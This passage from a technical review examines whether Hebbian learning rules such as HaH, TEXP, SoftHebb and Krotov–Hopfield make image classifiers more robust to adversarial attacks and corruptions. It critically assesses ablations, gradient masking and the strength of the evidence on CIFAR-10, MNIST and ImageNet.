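Two of the reduced networks did worse under attack than ordinary VGG-16. The network without the HaH cost was slightly worse, which could be chance if these are single runs that vary as much as the full network does. The network without the threshold was worse by much too large a margin to be chance. Only the network with batch normalisation did better than ordinary VGG-16, and the gain was small.

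The parts evidently depend on one another. Under the ℓ∞ attack, removing the cost loses 12.7 points, removing divisive normalisation loses 9.2 and removing the threshold loses 17.8. These losses add up to 39.7 points, although the whole method gained only 11.1, so the improvement can't be divided into fixed shares for each part. The losses may also be somewhat inflated. If Cekic and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the full network, those settings may not have suited the reduced networks.

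According to Cekic, the HaH cost makes the strongest responses harder to disturb, divisive normalisation uses them to suppress weaker and noisier ones, and the threshold removes many of the weak responses. On this account, thresholding is useful only if the surviving activations carry most of the information, and the HaH cost makes that likely.

The ablation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, partly because none of the three parts was tested alone. Puranik and colleagues later ran something close to one of the missing tests, putting a threshold in only the first layer of VGG-16, with batch normalisation and no Hebbian cost. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and from 13.2% to 20.5% under the ℓ2 attack. Both results beat those of the HaH network with batch normalisation, which had thresholds in six blocks as well as the Hebbian cost. The comparison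 isn't exact, because their threshold used the mean and standard deviation of each filter's outputs instead of keeping a fixed 20%. Still, it suggests that a threshold can raise measured robustness without Hebbian learning.

### Noise resistance did not guarantee attack resistance

All three reduced networks handled random noise better than ordinary VGG-16, including the two that did worse under attack. Without the threshold, for example, accuracy was 10.9 points higher than the ordinary network's on noisy images but 11.4 points lower under the ℓ2 attack. The ablation shows that better noise rejection need not make a network more robust to attack, although Cekic and colleagues write that HaH's noise rejection carries over, as expected, into adversarial robustness.

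Divisive normalisation may explain part of the split, because it amplifies responses in quiet areas of the image. In the earlier four-filter example, it multiplied responses to the nearly blank patch by 8.8, but those at the location with a strong response by only 1.6. Random noise affects both kinds of area, whereas an attacker can concentrate changes where amplification is greatest. If so, the threshold would be needed to discard many of the amplified responses. Cekic and colleagues did not test this, but they could by measuring where successful attacks change the image.

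The threshold could also matter because it masks gradients, in which case removing it would expose a weakness the network already had. Cekic and colleagues rejected this explanation because attacks that don't use gradients were no more successful, but that conclusion depends on how strong those attacks were.

### The anti-Hebbian term was never tested alone

The ablation removes the Hebbian and anti-Hebbian halves of the cost together. Setting λ to zero would remove only the anti-Hebbian half, so comparing that run with the full method would show what that half contributes. Neither the papers nor the dissertations by Cekic and Bakiskan report such a run. The released software's page compares only ordinary VGG-16 with the complete method.

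The anti-Hebbian updates are much weaker than the Hebbian ones, so their effect may be small. TEXP provides indirect evidence that they are unnecessary. The objective behind its main results only turns filters towards their inputs, yet the network withstood the same attacks better than HaH did. TEXP also changes the normalisation and the threshold, so this comparison cannot isolate the anti-Hebbian term either. The 2022 results support the combined Hebbian and anti-Hebbian objective but do not show that the anti-Hebbian half is needed.

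### More blocks helped until training failed

Cekic and colleagues also varied the number of HaH blocks from zero to six. They report that each additional block made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. They give these results only in a chart, without exact values for the gain from each block.

Robustness had not levelled off at six blocks, the most that could be trained. A version that kept the inputs to divisive normalisation at a usable size might gain more robustness from additional blocks, but would probably lose more clean accuracy. Each block in this experiment also added its own Hebbian training objective, normalisation and threshold, so the results cannot separate the benefits of Hebbian training and thresholding in deeper layers.

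## What changed when the Hebbian cost was rebuilt as the TEXP layer?

The tilted exponential (TEXP) layer replaces only the first layer of VGG-16, yet the resulting network was about twice as accurate under ℓ∞ attack as the six-block HaH network. Puranik and colleagues kept HaH's outline but derived the training objective and the competition between filters from communication theory instead of neuroscience. They started from the problem of identifying which of several known signals a radio receiver has picked up through noise.

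### From a noisy signal to a training objective

Suppose a transmitter can send any of M signals. TEXP treats each neuron's weight vector wᵢ as one of those signals, and models the layer's input as

x = wᵢ + n

where n is Gaussian noise with variance ν² in every dimension. The receiver loses nothing by reducing x to the M products x · wᵢ, the outputs of M matched filters. A real receiver knows the signals in advance, whereas a network has to learn its templates. Puranik and colleagues therefore look for the weights that make the training inputs most probable under the model, the standard method of maximum likelihood.

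If template i produced the input, the probability density of x is proportional to exp(−‖x − wᵢ‖²/2ν²). Dividing by the density of x as pure noise, which is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2ν²), cancels the terms in ‖x‖² and leaves

exp((x · wᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖²/2) / ν²)

If all the templates have the same length, the second term is the same for each and has no effect on the comparison between them. Write aᵢ for the response x · wᵢ and t, called the tilt, for 1/ν². Averaging over M equally likely templates and taking the logarithm gives the TEXP objective, which training tries to increase:

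log((1/M) Σ exp(t aᵢ))

To keep the lengths equal, TEXP divides each response by ‖wᵢ‖, as HaH does.

The model describes image patches only loosely, since they do not come from 64 fixed templates, and Puranik and colleagues don't expect it to be accurate. They use it to supply an objective that favours a few well-matched neurons for each input.

### A softmax in place of sorting

Differentiating the objective with respect to one neuron's weights gives

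t pᵢ (1/‖wᵢ‖) (x − aᵢ wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖), with pᵢ = exp(t aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t aⱼ)

The last bracket is the same as in HaH, so each update again turns the neuron towards the input, but the multiplier is different. Cekic and colleagues gave each filter one of two fixed multipliers, depending on whether it ranked in the top K. TEXP instead uses a softmax, pᵢ, which converts the responses into positive shares that add up to 1. The network uses a version of the objective divided by t, so pᵢ alone sets the multiplier.

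The table shows these rules applied to the four responses from the earlier HaH example, with K = 1 and λ = 0.1 for HaH and a tilt of 1.92 for TEXP. The last column shows a variant that Puranik and colleagues call balanced.

| Response | HaH multiplier | TEXP multiplier | Balanced TEXP multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.000 | +0.923 | +0.673 |
| 0.2 | −0.033 | +0.029 | −0.221 |
| 0.1 | −0.033 | +0.024 | −0.226 |
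| 0.1 | −0.033 | +0.024 | −0.226 |

In HaH, a tiny change in the responses can swap two filters in the ranking and turn a strong pull into a weak push, whereas TEXP always gives filters with almost equal responses almost equal pulls. The tilt, t, controls how selective the rule is. As t approaches zero, every filter gets the same multiplier, and as t grows, the strongest filter gets nearly all of the total. SoftHebb, like TEXP, weights its updates with a softmax.

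In the ordinary TEXP objective, every multiplier is positive, so even a badly matched filter turns slightly towards the patch. The filters can still learn different patterns because each one moves mostly in response to the patches it already fits better than the other filters do.

Puranik and colleagues checked this in two small simulations without labels, each with 20 neurons. In the first, the ten-dimensional inputs were noisy copies of two signals 45 degrees apart. Some neurons lined up with each signal, while the rest responded to both weakly or negatively. In the second, the signal varied continuously within a plane, more along one axis than the other. All 20 neurons turned into that plane and spread out over it, with more of them near the stronger axis. If each neuron had followed Oja's rule independently, all of them would have settled on the stronger axis.

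### The balanced objective brings back the push

The balanced version subtracts the mean response from each aᵢ before the exponential. This changes the multiplier from pᵢ to pᵢ − 1/M, which is negative for any neuron whose share is below average. In the two-signal simulation, the unused neurons then turned away from both signals.

This push is far stronger than HaH's because the balanced multipliers add up to zero, which makes the total push at each location equal to the total pull. In HaH, the total push is a tenth of the pull. Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning via Layerwise Tilted Exponentials*, a workshop paper on an earlier form of the method, warn that a heavily weighted balanced objective may do harm early in training. The filters start out random, so a weak response at that stage is a poor reason to push a filter away.

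All the models in the main 2024 results use the unbalanced objective, which has no explicit anti-Hebbian term. The evidence for adding one, as the balanced objective does, is weak. Neither paper tests the balanced version without adversarial training, and the comparisons that use adversarial training disagree. In the workshop paper, balancing raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 65.8% to 70.7%, but that test used only two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The 2024 paper reports 63.4% under all four AutoAttack attacks for what appears to be the same balanced network, since the clean, noise and corruption scores are identical. For the final TEXP design, the balanced version scored 64.8% and the unbalanced one 66.8%.

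### What the layer computes

A TEXP layer begins with the same length-normalised convolution as HaH but drops the ReLU and batch normalisation. At each location it passes the 64 filter responses yᵢ through a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(t_inf yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t_inf yⱼ)

In the radio model, pᵢ is the probability that template i produced the patch. The calculation is also a kind of divisive normalisation, since it divides one filter's exponential by the sum of all the filters' exponentials. In a talk about the method, *Communication-Theoretic Design Insights for NextG Infrastructure*, Madhow (2024) describes the calculation as a smoothed form of the operation in HaH.

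The layer then applies a threshold, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. For each filter and image, it computes the mean and standard deviation of pᵢ over the 1,024 locations, keeps values at least half a standard deviation above the mean, and sets the rest to zero. If the values were normally distributed, this would keep about 31% of them, compared with the fixed 20% in HaH. Unlike HaH's threshold, this one requires no sorting.

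The total loss is the usual classification loss minus α times the TEXP objective, averaged over locations, with α = 0.001.

The tilt in the objective, t, is ten times the tilt in the layer's own softmax, t_inf. Puranik and colleagues justify the difference by the noise level that ν² represents. Clean training images contain little noise, so the objective can favour the winners strongly. Images seen after training may contain much more, so the layer should make softer decisions. The researchers set t_inf to 1/√27, or 0.192, because each filter has 27 weights and the length of a patch grows roughly with the square root of that number. This makes t equal to 1.92.

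Suppose, for example, that a plain grey patch has all 27 values at 0.5, one filter matches it exactly, and 63 other filters are at right angles to it. The matching filter's share is 70% at the objective's tilt but only 2.6% at the layer's tilt, while the share of each other filter rises from about 0.5% to 1.5%.

The noise interpretation can't be taken literally at these settings. A tilt of 0.192 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than twice the 0-to-1 range of a pixel. The tilts are better seen as tuning parameters motivated by the theory.

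### Does a saturated softmax explain the robustness?

Puranik and colleagues argue that the softmax makes the layer less sensitive to small changes, using a layer of just two neurons. If Δ is the difference between their responses, the first output is

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−tΔ))

and its slope with respect to Δ is t z(1 − z). When one response is much larger than the other, z is close to 0 or 1 and the slope is close to zero, so a small disturbance hardly changes the output. Training helps by pushing the responses further apart. A ReLU has no such protection, because its slope is 1 for every positive response and a disturbance passes straight through.

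The argument is correct for neurons whose responses are far apart, but it does not cover near ties. When Δ is zero, the slope is t/4, so raising the tilt makes the output more sensitive there. At a tilt of 5, the slope is 0.03 when Δ = 1 but 1.25 when Δ = 0. An attacker can look for places where two filters are nearly tied.

A larger problem is that the tested layer doesn't come close to saturation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a pure white patch has the largest norm, and responses to it differ most between a filter that matches it exactly and one that points the opposite way. Even then, t_inf Δ is only 2, and z(1 − z) is still 42% of its maximum. For most patches and pairs of filters, z(1 − z) will be closer to its maximum, so saturation probably explains little of the robustness measured in these experiments.

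The threshold may matter more. Because the softmax outputs all stay fairly close to 1/64, the jump from zero to a value just above the threshold is larger than most of the differences among the values above it. The layer's output is therefore closer to binary than the two-neuron argument suggests. If the threshold does matter more, gradient masking may be part of the explanation, as it may be for HaH.

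### Results for a single TEXP layer

Puranik and colleagues trained the TEXP, HaH and ordinary networks five times each on CIFAR-10, again without corrupted or adversarial images. They attacked the networks with the full AutoAttack set and tested their robustness to corruption on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

| Test images | Ordinary VGG-16 | VGG-16 with one TEXP layer |
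|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.26 ± 0.04% | 88.28 ± 0.12% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 24.80 ± 1.24% | 75.14 ± 0.20% |
| Corruptions, average | 72.28 ± 0.26% | 80.40 ± 0.07% |
| Corruptions, worst kind | 46.86 ± 1.26% | 73.68 ± 0.22% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 2/255 | 10.30 ± 0.21% | 41.50 ± 0.21% |
| ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | 13.34 ± 0.14% | 50.90 ± 0.16% |
| ℓ1 attack, budget 3 | 10.14 ± 0.22% | 46.48 ± 0.95% |

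TEXP's gains under attack are much larger than HaH's, and its clean accuracy is about half a point higher. The differences are many times larger than the standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the TEXP network made about 50% more mistakes on clean images than ordinary VGG-16, and the ℓ∞ attack still made it misclassify about 53% of the images it had classified correctly. Puranik and colleagues describe these attacks as mild and leave strong ones to future work.

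The improvement on corrupted images was uneven. At the highest severity, in a single run, accuracy rose from 19.9% to 66.0% on low-contrast images and from 54.6% to 80.8% on pixelated ones. It fell from 63.8% to 51.8% on foggy images, and also fell on images with altered brightness or colour saturation. HaH did better than TEXP on both fog (62.8%) and contrast (76.0%). One possible reason is that fading an image shrinks the differences between responses. HaH's divisive normalisation cancels a change in the scale of all the responses, but TEXP's softmax cancels only a constant added to all of them, so it does not restore those differences.

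### Which part does the work?

Puranik and colleagues added the parts of TEXP one at a time and trained a network at each stage. These are single runs.

| Network | Clean | Noise | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.3% | 24.1% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| With threshold | 91.6% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 20.5% | 15.1% |
| With threshold and softmax | 90.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
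| Full TEXP, with the training objective | 88.1% | 75.5% | 42.0% | 51.4% | 47.2% |

Each addition raised accuracy under every attack and lowered it on clean images. The Hebbian objective, added last, contributed 17.5 of the 31.8 points gained under the ℓ∞ attack, or 55%. Its share was 40% under the ℓ2 attack and 27% under the ℓ1 attack, where the softmax contributed most.

This is better evidence for Hebbian training than the HaH ablation, because the last two rows differ only in whether α is zero. But the test adds the parts in only one order. Nobody has reported the objective with an ordinary ReLU and batch normalisation, so we don't know how much it would help without the softmax and threshold.

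The network in the third row has no Hebbian training, yet it scored higher than the full HaH network on clean images and under all three attacks. A good part of TEXP's advantage over HaH therefore comes from the operations inside the layer and would remain without the learning rule.

Puranik and colleagues also use the threshold-only network as a stand-in for stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence that randomly discards weak activations and that attackers later broke. They point out that the softmax and the objective add robustness beyond pruning alone. This answers the objection that TEXP is merely pruning, but it does not show whether an attack adapted to TEXP would succeed.

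Which responses compete with each other also appears to matter. In the workshop version, Puranik and colleagues ran one softmax over all 65,536 responses in the layer, instead of a separate softmax at each location. Its clean accuracy was 88.3%, about the same as the final design's, but its accuracy was only 27.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and 39.4% under the ℓ2 attack. With so many terms in the sum, a strong response at one location barely suppresses the other filters there. The earlier version also used different tilts and a different threshold, so local competition may not explain the whole gap.

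### Other networks and larger datasets

Puranik and colleagues put a TEXP layer at the front of two residual networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and the other on ImageNet (1,000 classes and larger photographs).

| Network | Clean | Noise | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 51.3% | 17.8% |
| Same, with TEXP | 78.4% | 31.4% | 56.7% | 26.0% |
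| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.5% | 55.6% | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Same, with TEXP | 72.0% | 62.6% | 41.8% | 26.6% |

The average gains on corrupted images are 5.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on ImageNet, compared with about 8 on CIFAR-10. At the highest severity on ImageNet, accuracy on the worst corruption stayed at 3.3%. These experiments tested only random noise and common corruptions. No published results cover TEXP under adversarial attack on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and HaH's ablation showed that a network can improve on noise while getting worse under attack.

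The workshop paper also reports attacks on a second architecture, a ResNet-20 with six TEXP layers trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 21.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and from 0.6% to 34.7% under the ℓ2 attack, while clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.7%. This suggests that the effect is not limited to VGG-16 and that TEXP can work in several layers at once. However, the test again used only two gradient attacks, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

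### Cost and unfinished work

TEXP trains much faster than HaH because it avoids sorting and changes one layer instead of six. One training pass through CIFAR-10 took 8.23 seconds on an A100 graphics card, about a quarter of the time HaH needed and 39% longer than ordinary VGG-16. The increase over VGG-16 was 46% on the older 1080 Ti. TEXP took almost exactly as long as VGG-16 to classify images.

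The main limitation Puranik and colleagues acknowledge is that they have no rule for choosing the tilts. They varied α and both tilts over wide ranges on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on corrupted images depended only mildly on them. Every setting gave a better trade-off than HaH. They did not repeat this test for accuracy under attack. The other networks needed different settings, chosen so that clean accuracy would fall by 3 to 4%. For ImageNet, the paper gives the objective's tilt as ten times the layer's but prints the same value, 0.656, for both, so anyone repeating that experiment would have to check the code.

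In February 2024, Madhow listed the choice of tilts and of the objective's weight as open questions, and told the audience that most of the work remained. Puranik presented the method again in December 2024 at a doctoral defence announced as *Towards Responsible ML*. No paper from 2025 or 2026 that extends TEXP was found. Madhow's publication list on ML Anthology has only the workshop paper and the 2024 paper on the subject, although it omits the HaH paper, which appeared at an image-processing conference. No independent replication was found either, so the evidence for TEXP still comes from the group that designed it.

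## Are networks trained only by local Hebbian rules more robust?

HaH and TEXP both combine Hebbian learning with a classification loss that acts on the same weights, so their results can't show how robust purely Hebbian features would be. Networks whose features are learned only by a local rule, without labels, test this more directly. The best-known result is encouraging, as a SoftHebb network withstood changes to handwritten digits about four times as large as those a conventional network could withstand. However, that network had only one hidden layer, networks using the Krotov–Hopfield rule did worse, and there are no known tests of attacks on deep networks with locally learned features.

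### The SoftHebb rule

SoftHebb trains a layer of competing neurons on inputs scaled to length 1. Each neuron computes its weighted input u = w · x, and a softmax across the layer converts these values into shares y. The weights then change by

Δw = η y (x − u w)

SoftHebb uses the same bracketed term as Oja's rule but multiplies it by the neuron's share instead of its response. A neuron therefore learns quickly from an input only if it matches that input better than its competitors do. The shares are never negative, so every update is Hebbian, though many are tiny. The rule is local because each connection uses only its own input, its own weight, and the receiving neuron's response and share.

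A neuron's weights stop changing, on average, when

average of (y x) = average of (y u) × w

The right-hand side points along w, so w must point in the direction of the average input, weighted by y. If y is large for one cluster of similar inputs and almost zero for the rest, this weighted average lies close to the cluster's centre.

For example, suppose a neuron wins outright for two equally common inputs, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), which scales to the length-1 vector w = (0.707, 0.707). With these weights, u is 0.99 for both inputs. The bracketed terms are (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the two updates cancel.

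As under Oja's rule, the length of w settles at 1, provided that u stays positive.

Moraitis and colleagues prove that the cluster centres are an equilibrium if each input comes from one of a fixed number of hidden causes and the clusters barely overlap. The proof does not show that training from random weights always reaches this equilibrium. The designer also has to choose the number of neurons in advance. In the main experiments, 2,000 neurons learned ten digits, so each neuron probably represents a particular way of writing a digit.

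### The same gradient as TEXP

When w has length 1, the gradient of the TEXP objective (divided by its tilt) becomes p (x − a w), where p is a neuron's softmax share and a is its response. This is SoftHebb's update in different letters. The match is exact if both softmaxes have the same tilt and SoftHebb's neurons have equal biases. (SoftHebb normally gives each neuron a bias that learns how common its cluster is.)

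Both derivations start by fitting a mixture of templates to the data. TEXP assumes Gaussian noise, whereas SoftHebb assumes that the probability of an input rises exponentially with the cosine of its angle to the template. The updates differ slightly if the weights do not have length 1, because SoftHebb pulls the length back to 1 and TEXP ignores it.

The two methods are also about equally selective. For long training runs on digits, Moraitis and colleagues used a softmax with base 1,000 instead of e, which corresponds to a tilt of 6.9. TEXP's objective has a tilt of 1.92, but its patches are not scaled to length 1. A grey patch with all 27 values at 0.5 has length 2.6, so a tilt of 1.92 has the same effect on it as a tilt of 5.0 on a patch of length 1.

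SoftHebb differs in that it learns its features only from a Hebbian objective. An attack on a SoftHebb network therefore tests Hebbian features learned without supervision, although in a much smaller network than VGG-16.

### SoftHebb under attack

Moraitis and colleagues tested SoftHebb on MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. The network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. After this layer had learned without labels, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The baseline was a network of the same size with ReLU neurons, trained entirely by backpropagation.

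The attack was PGD with 200 steps and five random restarts. Moraitis and colleagues give the perturbation budgets in 255ths of the pixel range, which suggests they used the ℓ∞ norm.

| Measurement | SoftHebb | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, MNIST | 97.80% | 98.65% |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 87.46% | 90.55% |
| Budget at which MNIST accuracy falls to about 50% | 64/255 | 16/255 |

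The last row is approximate because it comes from a chart. At 64/255, the baseline's accuracy was already zero. On Fashion-MNIST, the baseline started about three points higher than SoftHebb but fell below it under very small perturbations. SoftHebb also tolerated Gaussian noise much better.

A fourfold difference in budget is large, and the attack was reasonably thorough for its type. But PGD was the only attack used, so gradient masking could account for part of the difference. The baseline was also an undefended network, so the experiment shows that SoftHebb is more robust than plain backpropagation but doesn't establish that it is a strong defence.

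Large perturbations are easier to withstand on MNIST than on photographs because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. An attacker with a budget of 64/255 can brighten a black pixel only to dark grey, and a classifier that rounded every pixel to black or white would undo most of the attack. Rounding would destroy much of the information in a colour photograph, so the figure of 64/255 doesn't indicate how SoftHebb would do on CIFAR-10.

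### Is it the features or the softmax?

SoftHebb differs from the baseline in both how it learns and how its neurons respond. Moraitis and colleagues ran controls to separate these explanations.

In the first, Moraitis and colleagues replaced SoftHebb's features with those of two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and K-means, which divides the data into clusters and finds their centres. All three networks had 100 units. With a softmax, K-means reached 53.64% accuracy on clean digits and principal component analysis 28.55%, compared with 91.06% for SoftHebb. They therefore gave those two networks ReLUs instead, which raised their accuracy to 90.61% and 82.74%. SoftHebb was still the most robust of the three.

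For the second control, they used backpropagation to train a network with a softmax in its hidden layer. It reached 94.38% accuracy on clean MNIST images and 75.90% on clean Fashion-MNIST images, and was less robust than SoftHebb on both datasets. Longer training did not improve its clean accuracy. They conclude from the two controls that SoftHebb's robustness comes from the features it learns, not from its activation function.

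The second control shows that a softmax alone isn't enough, but the first is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because K-means also learns cluster centres. In theory, SoftHebb's weights converge to these centres too, so the two sets of features should be similar. The K-means network had ReLUs where SoftHebb had a softmax, and this may explain much of the difference in robustness. Both controls fit better with a combined effect, in which cluster-like features and a softmax help when they occur together. TEXP's ablation also suggests this, since both the softmax and the Hebbian objective improved accuracy under attack.

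Putting ReLUs on SoftHebb's trained weights would help to settle the matter, as would scaling the K-means centres to length 1 and using the same softmax as SoftHebb. A layer with random, untrained weights would be another useful control. Moraitis and colleagues mention earlier work in which such a layer classified well, so high clean accuracy on MNIST does not require good features.

### Do successful attacks look like another digit?

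Moraitis and colleagues also argue that SoftHebb often forces the attacker to create a real example of another class, an effect they call deflection. In their illustration, PGD had to make a 4 look like a 0 to a person before SoftHebb classified it as a 0. The same attack succeeded against the conventional network while the image still looked like a 4. They report deflection for clothing images as well. At intermediate perturbation budgets, the altered images look like blends of two classes.

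If deflection were complete, there would be no adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the network and a person would change their answers together. The evidence for deflection consists of example images. A proper test would compare the network's answers with people's labels for a large sample of the altered images. Moraitis and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

The pictures are some evidence against the crudest kind of gradient masking. If SoftHebb's gradients carried no information, following them would produce speckle, not the outline of another digit. PGD could still have missed smaller adversarial examples.

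### The Krotov–Hopfield rule

SoftHebb has no anti-Hebbian updates. The rule of Krotov and Hopfield includes them explicitly. In its simplest form, the fast version of the rule is

Δw = η g (x − (w · x) w)

where g is 1 for the neuron with the largest weighted input, −Δ for one lower-ranked neuron (usually the runner-up) and 0 for all the others. The positive number Δ sets the strength of the anti-Hebbian update. Krotov and Hopfield used 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. In those experiments they also replaced the usual condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1 with one on their fourth powers, which changes the second term in the bracket.

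The table gives the factor that multiplies the bracket under three rules, for four neurons with weighted inputs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. SoftHebb uses a base of 1,000 and equal biases, and Δ is 0.4.

| Weighted input | Oja | SoftHebb | Krotov–Hopfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.18 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |

Krotov and Hopfield's original version is slower and closer to biology. The neurons inhibit one another until their activities stop changing. Neurons whose final activity is above a threshold then receive a Hebbian update, those between zero and the threshold receive an anti-Hebbian one, and the rest do not learn. The fast version ranks the neurons instead of simulating this process.

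With 2,000 hidden neurons and a conventional output layer, the fast version misclassified 1.52% of MNIST test images, about the same as the 1.5% for a network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 49.25%, compared with 44.74% for backpropagation. Part of this performance comes from an unusual activation function, which on MNIST raises each positive weighted input to the power 4.5 and so magnifies differences between neurons. It would also magnify an attacker's changes, since a 10% rise in the weighted input increases the output by 54%.

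### What does the anti-Hebbian term add?

The most visible effect of the anti-Hebbian term is negative weights. Pixel values are never negative, so Hebbian updates can raise a weight towards a bright pixel's value or let it decay towards zero, but they do not push it below zero. An anti-Hebbian update can, because it subtracts part of the image. In the templates that Krotov and Hopfield show for MNIST, the weights range from −0.48 to 0.585. The templates therefore encode where ink should be absent as well as where it should be present.

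Krotov and Hopfield also compared the weights at the edges of the images, where pixels are almost always black. Backpropagation left large weights there, which an attacker could exploit by brightening pixels that carry no information about the digit. Their own rule reduced those weights to zero. This is a sensible reason to expect some robustness, but Krotov and Hopfield did not attack either network, and an attacker can still change the pixels in the middle.

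For a master's thesis, *Biological Networks as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Zanola (2022) trained networks with the slower version of the rule on 600 MNIST images, varying the strength of the anti-Hebbian term, Δ, from 0.01 to 0.07. Stronger anti-Hebbian learning produced broader regions of negative weight, but clean accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 88.2%. These appear to be single runs, and none used a Δ of zero or included an attack, so they show only that clean accuracy barely changed with Δ within this range.

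Other evidence concerns whether the Krotov–Hopfield rule makes neurons learn different features. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (Tambaş, Subaşı and Kabakçıoğlu, 2025) adds a Krotov–Hopfield update before each ordinary training step of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn to model the probability of their training images.

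On MNIST, with 500 hidden units and the quickest training procedure, the added update raised accuracy from 92.0% to 96.5% for one choice of random starting weights and from 94.6% to 95.6% for another. It also made the templates less alike. Tambaş and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each template and the one most similar to it, and the average fell from 0.41 to 0.37 in one version of the method and to 0.35 in the other. Randomly shuffling the components of the added update removed the improvement in performance, so the benefit did not come merely from adding noise to training.

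Tambaş and colleagues use "robustness" in their paper's title to mean that the network depends less on its starting weights and overfits less. They measured classification and reconstruction of clean images, not resistance to attack. Their results support the idea that competition makes features more diverse, but they added the Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

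### Krotov–Hopfield networks under attack

The Krotov–Hopfield network that Zanola attacked was not robust. It had one hidden layer of 361 neurons and an output layer trained by backpropagation, and it classified 88.18% of clean MNIST images correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget rose to 0.15, and was about 3% at 0.3. Many of its templates looked like digits, but these interpretable features did not protect it. Zanola's network was much smaller than Krotov and Hopfield's and learned its features from 1% as many images, so a full-sized one might do better.

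Zanola then replaced the output layer. A steep sigmoid function now sets a hidden neuron's output close to 1 if its response is within 5% of the strongest response, and close to 0 otherwise. The weight from each hidden neuron to each digit is the fraction of times that digit was the correct label when the neuron was active. This network's accuracy was 90.96% on clean images, 84.40% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and 84.22% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

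These scores almost certainly reflect gradient masking. Zanola also raised the FGSM budget to 1 and beyond, and accuracy never fell below 50.3%. A budget of 1 allows the attacker to replace any image with any other, so a successful attack must exist for every image. FGSM failed to find one about half the time. The steep sigmoid is a likely cause, because it is nearly flat except around its threshold, so it passes almost no gradient back to the pixels. The result shows only that FGSM stopped working, though Zanola interprets it as a powerful defence that reduces the attacker to chance.

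### A local rule with wider competition

A more recent comparison tested two local rules under the same attacks. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained the hidden layers of their network with

Δwⱼ = η zⱼ (x − Σₖ zₖ wₖ)

where zⱼ is the weighted input of neuron j. Oja's rule subtracts only the neuron's own contribution, zⱼwⱼ. This rule subtracts the contributions of all the neurons in the layer, so each one learns mainly from the part of the input that the layer does not yet account for.

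Suppose two neurons have both learned the same input x, which has length 1. Under Oja's rule, each bracket is x − x = 0, so neither neuron changes. With the competition, each bracket is x − 2x = −x, so both neurons weaken their response to x. The competition can therefore produce an anti-Hebbian update without a separate term for it or a choice of which neuron receives it.

After each update, Inoue and colleagues set any negative weights to zero, to imitate a network of purely excitatory neurons. About 90% of the weights ended up at zero. They trained the output layer with a similar Hebbian rule and random changes to its weights, reinforcing the changes that reduced the error.

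The network trained with the new rule was compared with a Krotov–Hopfield network and one trained by backpropagation, under FGSM and under PGD with 40 steps in the ℓ∞ norm. The accuracy curves appear to come from MNIST networks with a hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. The backpropagation network lost accuracy quickly under both attacks, while the two networks trained by local rules lost it more gradually under FGSM. Under PGD, the Krotov–Hopfield network's accuracy also collapsed, but the new rule's network stayed steady up to a perturbation budget of about 0.1, after which its accuracy fell linearly.

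The Krotov–Hopfield result shows that a single-step attack can make a network look more robust than it is. If Inoue and colleagues had tested only FGSM, both local rules would have looked robust. The result also shows that learning hidden features without labels or backpropagation is not enough to make a network robust, since both rules do this and only one withstood PGD.

The comparison is weakened by restricting all three networks to non-negative weights. With a single hidden layer, this restriction cut the clean accuracy of backpropagation from 98.26% to 94.47%. It also removed the negative weights that the Krotov–Hopfield rule normally learns through its anti-Hebbian term, so the PGD result applies to a restricted version of that rule. However, Zanola's unrestricted network failed even under FGSM.

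The new rule's accuracy was modest. Under the same restriction, it reached 94.20% on clean MNIST images when backpropagation trained the output layer and 90.77% when the new rule trained that layer too. On CIFAR-10 it reached 33.98%. A network that keeps its accuracy up to a perturbation budget of 0.1 on MNIST is more robust than an ordinary one, but Inoue and colleagues say that other biologically inspired defences do better.

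### An early attempt with backpropagation in both directions

Pontes-Filho and Liwicki (2018), in *Bidirectional Learning for Robust Neural Networks*, tried to obtain a Hebbian effect without a local rule. They used backpropagation to train one set of weights in both directions, from images to labels and from labels to images. If a neuron must help generate the pattern that activates it, its weights should come to resemble that pattern, as they would under Hebbian learning.

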